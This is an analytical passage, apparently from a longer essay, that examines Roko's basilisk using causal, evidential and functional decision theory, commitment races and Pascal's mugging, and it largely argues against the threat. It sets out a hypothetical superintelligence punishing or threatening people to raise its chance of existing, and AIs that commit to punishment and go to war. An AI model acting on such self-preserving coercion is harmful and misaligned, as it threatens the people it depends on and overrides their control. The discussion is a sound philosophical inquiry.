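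Such a punishment might help the agent stay in existence by deterring people from attacking it, but it would not affect whether people built the agent in the first place. The agent might also want people to build others like it, and punish those who had refused to help with the first one as a warning. That could help secure the existence of its successors but not its own. In both cases, punishing someone who opposed the agent last week would probably be a more effective warning than punishing an engineer for what she did fifty years ago.

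An agent as powerful as the one in the usual story would have even less use for a reputation. If it controls the world and nobody can resist it, it is in the position of the chain store after the twentieth town. It can stop people from opposing it by locking a door or disabling a weapon, without frightening them. An agent that suspects it has rivals elsewhere in the universe might still care how it looks to them, but it is not obvious why its treatment of people who failed to help build it would deter those rivals from anything.

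An agent with no rivals, no taste for punishment and no binding instructions from its makers therefore has no causal reason to punish anyone. Any reason it did have would have to come from non-causal influence.

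## Can a punishment influence earlier choices without causing them?

LessWrong writers often explain non-causal influence with two computer programs called Alice and Bob. Alice runs first and has to decide whether to leave Bob a large sum of money. Bob will not run until years later, but Alice has a complete copy of his code. Suppose the code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left the money and things she hates if she didn't. Alice can learn of this threat by reading the code, before Bob has run or sent her anything. In the basilisk version, Alice's help also makes it more likely that anyone ever runs Bob.

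When Alice works out what Bob's code does if she refuses, she performs the same calculation that Bob will perform later, so nothing has to travel back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this kind of link to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7336 as the answer to 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other to do so. Both displays depend on what the sum comes to, a link that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. A coincidence involves no such link. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

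### What Bob does under each theory

Suppose Alice refused, other people built Bob anyway, and he now has to decide whether to punish her.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he won't punish Alice, because punishing her now wouldn't cause anything he wants. Alice can see this in his code, so she was never under threat.

Evidential decision theory gives the same result for a different reason. If Bob did not know whether he existed, it might be good news to learn that he was the punishing sort, since people might build that sort more often. But he already knows he exists, so learning that he is about to punish Alice cannot raise the probability of his existence, which is already 1. He learns only that he is about to waste some resources. Evidential and policy-based theorists disagree here, although they agree about Newcomb's problem.

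A policy-based Bob works out which policy would have been best, without assuming that he exists. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this *policy selection*. The agent first chooses a complete list of actions, one for each observation it might make, and then takes the action listed for what it has observed. Bob's observation is "I exist and Alice refused". If the best list pairs that observation with "punish", he punishes her, even though he can see that sparing her would now leave him better off.

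### Parfit's hitchhiker

One problem has persuaded many people that this way of deciding is sensible, though it may seem perverse. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he is lying. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Parfit.

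In the city, a causal theorist keeps the money because he is already safe. An evidential theorist also keeps it, since it would be bad news to learn that he was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Someone who follows functional decision theory pays. The average losses are very different:

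The expected amount is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a man who would pay, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a man who would not.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal and evidential theorists would both gladly commit in advance to paying. If making that commitment is rational, they argue, acting as though you had made it should be rational too. They apply the same argument to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. There, an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold, because she will leave the extra $1,000 behind only if she cannot see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that a rational person should expect to end up worse off by learning something.

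In the basilisk version, the agent's existence corresponds to the ride and punishment to the $1,000. The agent already exists when it punishes people, just as the hitchhiker has already had the ride when payment is due. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore needs a reason to treat Bob differently.

The driver's situation differs from that of the earlier people in ways that may matter. She wants the money, so she has a reason to rescue men who would pay. The earlier people do not want anybody tormented, so, as with the vengeful agent, they have a reason to help only if they fear that the punishing agent will exist without their help. The driver can also question the man in front of her, whereas the earlier people have no agent to question.

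The two cases also differ on Gauthier's later view. The man who pays the driver is keeping a promise that saved his life, whereas Bob, if he punishes Alice, is carrying out a threat that failed. One can therefore approve of paying the driver and still think Bob should spare Alice, unless his policy gained him enough from other people to make up for the loss.

### When punishing is the better policy

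To a policy-based agent, the question is whether the extra chance of existing is worth the cost of the punishment. Let existing be worth V and not existing be worth nothing. If the agent's policy is not to punish, it exists with probability p0 and keeps all of V, so the policy is worth p0V. If its policy is to punish, it exists with probability p1 and has V − C left. Punishing is the better policy when

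p1(V − C) > p0V

Multiplying out and moving the terms in V to one side gives p1V − p0V > p1C. Dividing both sides by p1V gives

(p1 − p0)/p1 > C/V

The left side is the share of a punishing agent's chance of existing that comes from its policy, and the right side is the share of its value that it gives up by punishing.

If p0 = 0.500, p1 = 0.501 and C/V = 0.0001, the left side is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. This is twenty times the right side, so punishing is worthwhile for the agent. But the policy raises the agent's chance of existing by only 0.001, and in nearly every history in which it punishes people, it would have existed without the policy.

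If p1 equals p0, the left side is zero, and punishing is not worthwhile for any C above zero. The same is true if the agent treats its existence as settled, because both probabilities are then 1. The causal and evidential verdicts on Bob are therefore special cases of the same formula. If suffering is necessary, so that p0 is zero, the left side is 1, and punishing is worthwhile whenever the agent loses less by punishing than its existence is worth to it.

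The formula compares punishing with doing nothing. If the agent could also promise rewards, p0 should be its chance of existing under the best policy without suffering, and V should be reduced by the value the agent gives up to provide the rewards.

### How much tracking is enough?

The earlier people cannot observe the agent's policy, so they respond to their beliefs about it. This means p1 can differ from p0 only to the extent that those beliefs track the policy.

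One way to measure tracking is to take the probability people would assign to punishment if the agent's policy were to punish, and subtract the probability they would assign if it were not. Alice has Bob's code, so she would assign 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and her tracking is 1. A man who would assign 30 per cent in both cases has a tracking of 0. He may be frightened enough to help, but he would help a merciful agent as much as a cruel one, so his fear raises p0 and p1 equally.

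Suppose that full tracking would raise the agent's chance of existing by 0.01, and that the effect shrinks in proportion as tracking falls. If tracking is t, then p1 − p0 = 0.01t. Let p1 be about 0.5 and C be one millionth of V. The condition becomes

0.01t/0.5 > 0.000001

so punishing pays if t is above about 0.00005, or one part in 20,000. The required tracking falls in step with the cost:

| Cost of punishing as a share of V | Tracking needed |
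|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00000005 |

These numbers are why people who have long thought about the basilisk can still fail to address each other's arguments. One side argues that people understand a future superintelligence too poorly for its policy to influence their choices. The other side replies that when punishment takes so few of the agent's resources, even a very poor understanding would be enough.

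### Would the agent prefer to bluff?

In his 2014 comment on the basilisk, Yudkowsky followed the no-gain objection with another, meant to hold even for agents with unusual decision theories. Any agent that could influence people by blackmail would prefer that they believe in the punishment without it having to carry the punishment out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by persuading the other to cooperate and then defecting. The other player can rule this out only by knowing a great deal about how the first one decides. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

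Commenters on LessWrong have made the same point to frightened readers. To give the agent a reason to follow through, a person would have to be able to tell an agent that really will punish from one that only wants people to think so. They say that someone who has never thought the problem through to the level of mathematics or a particular design cannot do this, and that the agent would know it. One commenter recalled that when somebody asked whether a superintelligence could really put the relevant probability below one in a trillion trillion, Soares flatly answered yes.

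Defenders of the basilisk reply that a person could predict whether a superintelligence would punish people without understanding its whole mind. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn sooner than a queen. Similarly, whether the agent punishes people might depend on little more than the basilisk argument, which human beings can follow. If the argument is sound, people's beliefs about the agent's policy will track that policy because the same reasoning produces both.

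This is the defender's best reply, and the table shows that it has some force. To answer it, a sceptic has to claim that people's beliefs would hardly depend on the agent's policy, not just that people would predict the agent badly.

It is quite plausible that people's tracking would be zero, meaning that their expectation of punishment would not depend on whether the agent would actually punish. Unlike a chess program, which gains nothing by surprising the spectators, the agent saves C by surprising Alice. It can follow the basilisk argument to the end, note that frightened people have done the same, and then leave them alone. Unless people could detect that last step, they would expect punishment either way. There need not be any dependence, even one part in 20,000. A merchant in 1500 who guessed the price of wheat in 2026 might have been right by luck, but his guess would not have depended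 on the price at all.

Punishing is the better policy only if people's beliefs track the agent's choice, meaning that what they believe depends on whether it will punish. Following the argument does not provide this tracking either. Someone who concludes that the agent will punish because punishing is the better policy has already assumed that their own belief depends on whether it will.

Averaging over our uncertainty about tracking does not show that the agent would punish. A defender could argue that if there is a 1 per cent chance that tracking is 0.01, its average value is 0.0001, which is twice what the agent needs in the one-in-a-million case. But the agent would have far better evidence than we do about what people believed and why, and it would punish them only if it found that their beliefs had tracked its policy closely enough. So a person who accepts these figures, and everything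 else in the argument, should think there is about a 1 per cent chance that the agent punishes.

Very low thresholds are also sensitive to small side effects. With a tracking of 0.00005, the policy adds only one in two million to the agent's chance of existing. If the same slight awareness of the policy led people to work slightly harder on building something kinder, the gain could vanish or become a loss.

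If Alice has Bob's code and can work out what it does, Bob cannot bluff, and a policy-based Bob may have a reason to punish. But no human has anything like that code, and nobody has described how people's present beliefs about the later agent could reflect its actual decision.

### What the two papers show about blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* discuss blackmail, and people on both sides of this question cite such work. But the papers' examples are about victims, and the results are narrower than either side tends to suggest.

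Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. She has written a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million, and once she releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the program can stop it. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the program will pay. After the release, a program that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. If the program instead chooses the best policy, it would refuse to pay, and she doesn't release the virus because she can foresee the refusal.

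Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example with smaller sums and allow the blackmailer to make mistakes. The victim can pay $1,000 or suffer a leak that costs her $1 million. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for a policy of paying. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and above that rate a follower of functional decision theory pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost her only $110.) Whether functional decision theory recommends refusing blackmail therefore depends on how well the blackmailer predicts the victim.

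Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation as influence. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask her for $1,000, but sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that she has no termites. An evidential theorist therefore pays, which lets the predictor collect money from people whose houses are sound. Causal and functional theorists both refuse, because neither paying nor having a policy of paying affects whether there are termites.

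In each of these examples, the papers calculate the result from stated assumptions. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the blackmailer can read the victim well and that she holds back when she foresees a refusal. That refusing is *rational* in such cases is a further claim, which the papers defend mainly on the ground that refusers do better on average.

The papers do not show that a policy-based agent would blackmail anyone. In their examples, the blackmailer predicts the victim. The basilisk's victim has to predict the blackmailer instead, which is much harder because the blackmailer is a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

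Both papers also acknowledge a large gap in the theory. Applying it requires knowing what would be different if the agent's decision procedure gave a different answer, and Soares and Fallenstein say that no fully satisfactory way of formalising this exists. Yudkowsky and Soares take a diagram of what depends on what as given, and they call working out such a diagram from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In the case of the basilisk, the disputed question is whether people's fears depend on the later agent's policy. Functional decision theory cannot settle this, because it takes the answer as an input.

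### Objections to functional decision theory

Academic philosophers have mostly been unconvinced. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz explains why, as a journal referee, he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which the editors then rejected. He asks readers to imagine that they can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a situation again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theorists point out that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Bob is in the same position, since failing to exist is no longer an option for him. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

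In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns this complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will bring, you should choose the option that gives you the most. He illustrates it with two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation. According to MacAskill, you should take the left box under functional decision theory.

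A defender can accept this, because someone whose policy is to take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it and saves $100 in every other case. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory can leave an agent badly off in its actual situation, because that is only one of the situations its policy covers, though this reasoning is hard to hold on to when the agent can see the bomb.

Bob knows that he exists, that Alice refused, and that punishing her will leave him worse off. If Guaranteed Payoffs is correct, it is irrational for him to punish her, whatever his policy might have achieved. A defender of the basilisk has to reject the principle, and should therefore be willing to take the bomb.

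#### Do its followers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory largely on the grounds that people who follow it tend to end up richer in their examples. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one compares. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay the $1 do far better than those who refuse. Functional decision theorists may do better over a whole lifetime because they face fewer blackmailers, but so would a causal decision theorist who was too proud to pay. An engineer could get much the same benefit by giving an agent different desires without changing its decision theory.

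MacAskill similarly distinguishes between judging agents and judging acts. It might be best to *be* someone who follows functional decision theory, even if some of the acts it recommends are irrational. Lewis and Parfit took this view of threats. Yudkowsky and Soares find it unsatisfactory because it leaves causal decision theorists with a theory that recommends they stop using it. Some causal decision theorists accept this.

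Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory led them to do it. They say they have been unable to construct a fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival, but they have not proved that none exists. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

Schwarz offers a case that closely resembles the basilisk. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended having no children, the man might not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So under that theory, he should have the child. He accepts a lasting loss to "secure" an existence he already has, as the later agent would by punishing people. In this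 case, followers of causal decision theory have much better lives.

Defenders of functional decision theory object that Schwarz's comparison is unfair, because he gives the son who follows causal decision theory a father who follows functional decision theory. In a fairer version, father and son would follow the same theory. Fathers who follow causal decision theory would then have no children, so the contented sons in Schwarz's example would never exist. This is a reasonable correction to the comparison, but it does not answer Schwarz's more basic complaint, because anyone deliberating about the question already exists.

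#### What counts as the same reasoning?

Other objections concern the idea of dependence. The output of a decision procedure for a given input is a mathematical fact, so a functional decision theorist who considers doing something else has to suppose that this fact is false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that logic, if functional decision theory recommended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may turn out to be contradictory. They regard the difficulty as technical. That seems fair as long as the agent does not yet know what it will decide, but the theory still lacks a method for working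 out what would follow from such a supposition.

MacAskill doubts that most predictors reason the same way as the people they predict. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A predictor could then do better than chance by asking people where they come from. She would not be running anything like their decision procedure, so on the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill thinks accepting it would make the theory much less appealing, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

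In the basilisk case, the earlier people are much more like the predictor who asks about nationality than like one who runs a simulation. They form their expectations from general ideas about rational agents, and perhaps from films. On MacAskill's reading, the agent's policy would have no influence over them, so under functional decision theory it should not punish them. A defender who thinks such loose resemblances count has to explain why they matter more than the resemblance between two pink calculators.

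MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. The two machines calculate different things if the minus sign means the same in both places, but they calculate the same thing in different notation if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right. Whether a worried reader in 2040 and a superintelligence in 2090 are following the same argument is even harder to say. Even if some cases are clear, he thinks others will fall on a smooth range between mere correlation and true prediction, and that it is implausible that what an agent should do changes suddenly at some point along it.

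### Which theory would the agent adopt?

Even if functional decision theory is mistaken, the agent might still follow it, so the prediction depends on how the agent would actually decide.

One might expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to move to a policy-based theory, since agents with such theories do better in so many of the standard examples. Soares and Fallenstein show why an agent that starts with causal decision theory would go only part of the way. They imagine one that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3, and the other player gets nothing. The order of events is:

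chance to rewrite itself → somebody copies the agent → each copy has a chance to rewrite itself → the copies play

At the first chance, the agent can see that rewriting itself to cooperate will cause *both* players to cooperate, so it rewrites itself and gets 2. If it misses that chance, it will not take the second one, because by then its copy is a separate machine and rewriting itself would not affect what the copy does. Both copies defect and get 1, although they want exactly what the original wanted.

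In general, a causal agent will rewrite itself to handle predictions and copies made after the rewrite, because the rewrite can affect them. It has no reason to change how it deals with predictions made earlier. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with another version of the virus story, in which the researcher obtained the program's original code before it could rewrite itself. If the program could commit itself to refusing, the researcher would foresee this from the code and never release the virus. But a causal program regards her prediction as beyond its control. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million if the virus comes, so it declines to commit itself, and might even pay up to $49 million to avoid committing.

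The earlier people's beliefs are an extreme case of this kind. These people formed their beliefs in 2040, before the agent was running and could rewrite itself. An agent that begins with causal decision theory might therefore turn itself into one that reliably carries out threats against its contemporaries, but it would not start punishing people for what they did before it existed.

This closes off only one route to the basilisk. A powerful agent might still reason about policies if it had never followed causal decision theory. Its makers might give it a policy-based theory on purpose, or it might pick one up while it was still learning. It would then have no obvious reason to switch, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory, as far as they know, approves of its own continued use in fair problems. Soares and Fallenstein treat the causal agent's half-measures as a defect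 and hope that designers will find something better.

Some defenders go further and claim that any superintelligence would adopt such a theory once it realised that there might be many possible worlds, and that its policy could affect how many of them contained it. But a causal agent can believe in many possible worlds, and care about all of them, while still counting only the effects that its actions cause. Unless it already accepts non-causal influence, it will not see punishing people as a way to change how many worlds contain it.

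An agent that did choose among policies would still need the rest of the inequality to favour punishment. It would have to find that people's beliefs had tracked its policy, and that foreseeing the punishment had made people more inclined to build it. The second condition depends on the people, who can also choose policies and may decide that the best one is to ignore such threats.

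## How would the threatened people respond?

A policy-based agent gains by punishing only if the policy makes the agent's existence more likely, and that depends on how people respond to the threat. Under premise 6, they help. If they carry on as before, p1 equals p0 and the agent gains nothing from the policy. If they obstruct the agent, p1 falls below p0, and the agent would be better off without the policy even if punishing used no resources. Weak tracking shrinks the difference between p1 and p0, but it cannot raise p1 above p0 when people obstruct the agent.

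### Refusing to respond to threats

In an angry comment under Roko's post, Yudkowsky proposed a policy of taking part in all mutually beneficial non-causal deals and ignoring all attempts at non-causal blackmail. He called this an "obvious equilibrium" but admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory well enough to prove it.

To follow this policy, a person must be able to tell a deal from a threat. One rough test is whether they would have been better off if the other party had never tried to influence them. Gauthier's farmer and his neighbour both gain from their agreement, whereas a kidnapper leaves the family worse off whether or not they pay. By this test, the prospect of torment is plainly a threat, but an offer of a long and happy life is not. Someone with Yudkowsky's policy could therefore ignore the later agent's punishments and still respond to its rewards, so an agent that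 expects to deal with such people has another reason to prefer rewards.

People who refuse to help whatever the agent does remove its motive to threaten them. In the two-stage game, the agent gained from committing itself to punish only because people then helped. If they were going to refuse anyway, the commitment would only lower its payoff from 6 to 5, so an agent that foresaw their refusal would not commit itself.

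However, refusing can be risky. In that game, people do better by refusing only if the chance of punishment is below one in ten. If punishment were 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of helping, the chance would have to be below one in 10,000. People who recommend refusing must think the chance is that low. Their main argument is that an agent gains nothing by threatening people who won't respond, but refusal would deter only agents that punish for gain.

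Yudkowsky also told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, which is a way to keep tracking low. He thought people should leave any non-causal deals worth making to a benevolent superintelligence. He suggested that it could also counteract whatever people had done in response to real blackmail, so that the blackmailer would gain nothing.

#### Can people stick to it?

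People often give in to threats. Families pay ransoms, governments negotiate with hostage-takers, and few people can just decide never to give in. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, recalls that when he first learned about the idea behind updateless decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on. He is now glad he was not able to commit himself to anything.

The people the basilisk threatens can refuse its demands more easily than a kidnapped child's parents can refuse a ransom. A kidnapper can put pressure on the parents while the ransom is still worth having. The basilisk can torture people only after it exists, when giving in can no longer affect its creation. So people need to resist only the fear of punishment, and they can do this by living as they would have lived anyway.

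Some people may still give in. Suppose the threat would raise the agent's chance of existing by 0.01 if everyone it frightened complied, but only one in twenty does. The threat then raises that chance by 0.0005, which may be enough for an agent that can punish with almost no effort. The motive to punish weakens if most people refuse, but it disappears only if nearly everyone does.

People who would refuse whatever the agent did might still be in danger because others can be persuaded. If the agent can identify these firm refusers, it gains nothing directly by punishing them. But if it always spared them, everyone else would have a reason to become firm too, so it might do better to punish everyone who refuses. That would matter only if people could tell whether the agent punishes all refusers or only the persuadable ones, which would require knowing even more about its mind than whether it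 punishes at all.

#### Is it too late to adopt?

On LessWrong in 2025 and 2026, a user who feared the basilisk asked for one clear reason not to worry about it, and later went through the answers in a long post. The user feared, among other things, that readers who had already thought hard about the argument might have passed a "logical event horizon", after which deciding to ignore it could only make things worse for them.

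This fear is hard to reconcile with the decision theory it depends on. Parfit's hitchhiker pays the driver because paying is the best policy, whether or not he swore to. If a policy-based agent can act on the best policy without having committed itself earlier, so can a person. Reading about the threat also doesn't help the agent, which benefits only from what people do afterward. Someone who gave money last year out of fear can stop this year.

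A person who follows causal decision theory cannot use this reply, because they believe they cannot influence the agent's policy. They compare the trouble of helping with the expected punishment, as the driver did with the parking meter.

#### What if the agent commits first?

A more serious objection is that the later agent could have a policy of punishing people no matter how firmly they refuse. Kokotajlo describes how this kind of contest can arise between agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not how their options arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by committing first, for example by throwing the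 steering wheel out of the window.

An agent commits "first" here if the other agent learns of that commitment before making its own. The later agent could therefore commit first if people worked out its policy before settling on theirs. The worried LessWrong user feared that this had already happened.

However, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it. The earlier people have not seen the later agent commit itself to anything. They have only imagined that it might, and they can just as easily imagine an agent that commits itself to sparing everyone. The agent, by contrast, may have good records of what people did, so if either side can see what the other did before choosing, it is the agent.

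Committing early is also risky, because two sides can do it without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo gives the example of two artificial intelligences that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly, so when they meet, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war. An agent that committed to punishing all refusers could make a similar mistake. If people turned out to have ignored the threat, it would have to bear C and gain nothing.

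Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would not reward such tactics. Suppose two people can share $10, and one insists on $6, threatening that otherwise both will get nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so it earns less than asking for a fair half, even if the person commits to it earlier.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less confident. He replied that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described what a solution should look like but had not found one. The April 2025 LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could escape this kind of influence by making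 its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days.

Refusal therefore does not guarantee that nobody will be punished. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might commit itself to punishing those who refuse because the commitment looked worthwhile beforehand, and then be unable to back out. It could punish people who never give in, even though it gains nothing by doing so. But those punishments would result from a failed gamble and would not have helped the agent to exist.

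### Working against the agent

People who believe that a certain kind of agent would torture them have a reason to stop anyone from building it. Roko drew this conclusion himself.

Suppose 10,000 people hear about the threat and believe it. Out of every 1,000, 2 help the agent, 5 oppose it, and 993 do nothing. That makes 20 helpers and 50 opponents. If p0 is 0.3, and each helper raises the agent's chance of existing by 0.0001 while each opponent lowers it by the same amount, then

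p1 = 0.3 + (20 × 0.0001) − (50 × 0.0001) = 0.297

The threat frightens 20 people into helping but lowers the agent's chance of existing by 0.003. An agent that could foresee this would want to be known as merciful.

These numbers are invented, and a defender can change them. The threat would break even if each helper achieved 2.5 times as much as each opponent. If each helper achieved three times as much, p1 would be 0.301 and the threat would work. One gifted engineer may do more for a project than three protesters can do against it, but one opponent might be a legislator or the person who decides whether to fund the laboratory. So counting frightened helpers is not enough to show that p1 is greater than p0.

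The defender can also argue that fear makes opposition irrational for each person, even if everyone would be best off if they all opposed. In the example, opposing reduces a person's own danger very little, whereas helping might let her escape punishment altogether. The worried LessWrong user compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people would be safe if they all refused to give in, but each is tempted to do so.

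Another commenter replied that people would face this dilemma only if they already expected one another to build a torturing agent rather than some other kind. That would require many people to settle on the same strange and menacing project. This is a good reply to the idea that the dilemma arises by itself. It is weaker against someone who, like this user, thinks almost any superintelligence would turn out to be a punisher, but that view depends on all the earlier premises.

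### Rival agents

The threat is meant to make people help one possible agent, but there could be others. A rival might want to exist instead of the first agent and punish everyone who helped it. Other agents might punish people for giving in to threats, or reward them for refusing. Several LessWrong commenters argued that these possibilities cancel out, so people should ignore them all.

The opposing threats don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose an engineer would lose 1 unit by helping A, and 10,000 units if either agent punished her. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A will exist and punish her for refusing, and a 1 in 1,050 chance that B will exist and punish her for helping. Helping A would reduce her expected punishment by about 0.48 units, less than the 1 unit she would lose by helping. She should therefore carry on with her life, even though she considers A slightly more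 likely.

If each punishment did her a million units of harm, the same small difference in probability would amount to about 48 units, and she should help. So the argument that rivals cancel out becomes less reliable as the threatened harm grows. But nobody can tell whether the chance of such an agent is one in 1,000 or one in 1,050. If she swapped the two guesses, by the same calculation she should avoid helping A.

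The worried user replied that the possibilities are not equally likely. A superintelligence would probably want to exist, and many more people have heard of an agent that punishes those who refuse to help it than of one that punishes those who help. The familiar story might therefore be a *focal point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Another commenter answered that how well known an agent is has very little to do with which superintelligence people end up building.

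A wish to exist does not favour A over B, either, because B has the same wish. If the basilisk argument works for A, it should give B a reason to threaten people too. The user suggested that the possible agents might cooperate and behave as one, since none of them would exist if people built nothing. The commenter objected that making one agent more likely makes another less likely. The user replied that two very similar agents might see themselves as the same agent. But then A would hardly care which of them people built, so it would have little reason to threaten anyone over the choice. The user answered that A might care about even tiny differences, and the commenter observed that the argument was going in circles.

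Giving in could also attract further threats. When English kings paid Danegeld to Viking raiders, the raiders came back for more. One commenter thought that people who respond to the most aggressive agent would give others a reason to threaten them too.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with an immensely long and happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's. The story illustrates how someone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous outcomes can be talked into almost anything.

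One reply is that Pascal has overlooked other possibilities. The mugger might have magical powers but use them to torment anyone who pays him. If this is about as likely as the promised reward, the two possibilities roughly cancel, and Pascal should keep his wallet.

In both the basilisk and the mugging, an enormous harm makes up for a small probability, and the story directs attention to one possibility out of many. But the worried user pointed out a real difference. Nobody has any independent reason to believe in the mugger's powers, whereas many people expect human beings to build a superintelligence, perhaps within decades. A superintelligence with almost any goals would also have a reason to want to exist, so its wishes are less arbitrary than a magician's.

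This makes *some* superintelligence much more credible than the mugger's magic, but it doesn't do the same for one that tortures people who failed to help create it, because that also requires the other premises to be true. Someone could think a superintelligence is 90 per cent likely and still put the chance of the basilisk at one in a billion.

Two participants in the exchange gave guesses that differ by a factor of ten million, and neither guess is based on any measurement. The worried user thought that responding to the basilisk would change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. The other participant put the chance that such an agent would revive and torture him at about one in 10 billion, and said he might be wrong by a factor of 100 either way.

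### Not knowing what would help

Even people who want to obey the threat may not know how. When one commenter asked what the agent would want people to do, the worried user answered that it would want whatever made it more likely to exist. That answer is too general to act on. An engineer who joins a laboratory might speed up A, B, or a benevolent agent that would prevent both. If she publishes a method for making AI safer, she might delay a cruel agent, or she might reassure investors and bring it closer.

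Suppose each helper picks an act that helps A 55 per cent of the time and one that hinders it by the same amount 45 per cent of the time. On average, twenty helpers then do A only as much good as two who always choose correctly. If they are right only half the time, they do it no good on average. A could still reward people for trying, but their efforts would not have made it more likely to exist.

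Opponents have the same difficulty, so ignorance brings p1 and p0 closer together without showing which is larger. Ignorance is also less of a problem for a defender who claims only that the threat would bring about *some* superintelligence sooner. Money for computer hardware would probably do that. The worried user's long post argued that someone who could not rule out the basilisk should accelerate AI progress in general. But faster progress might equally help a rival that punishes such people, or an agent that kills everyone, including those who built it. The advice follows only if the basilisk is more likely than these alternatives, or much worse.

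### Would other powerful agents forbid it?

Some LessWrong writers hope that powerful agents would develop norms against extortion, even if they never met. A norm here is a rule that most agents in a group can work out for themselves, and that benefits all of them if most follow it. Carrying out a threat harms the victim and uses up the threatener's resources, so agents that might all threaten one another would do better if none of them did.

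The worried user doubted that such a norm would protect humans. People kill microbes with soap without feeling that they have broken an agreement, and they kill and eat animals that cannot argue for better treatment. Superintelligences might likewise protect only those able to bargain with them. One possible answer is that no agent could be sure it was the strongest. If it felt free to harm weaker minds, a stronger one might treat it the same way. The user found this inconclusive.

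Agents that do meet could enforce such a norm. If the later agent expected to lose, on average, a millionth of its resources to another agent that objected to torture, the threat would have to account for more than a millionth of its chance of existing to be worthwhile. A threat that worked at all could easily meet that condition. But civilisations may be too far apart ever to meet, and the user thought that hostile superintelligences might outnumber friendly ones. Nobody has any evidence about how superintelligences behave towards one another, so these norms are a reason for hope but not proof that people are safe.

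### What people have actually done

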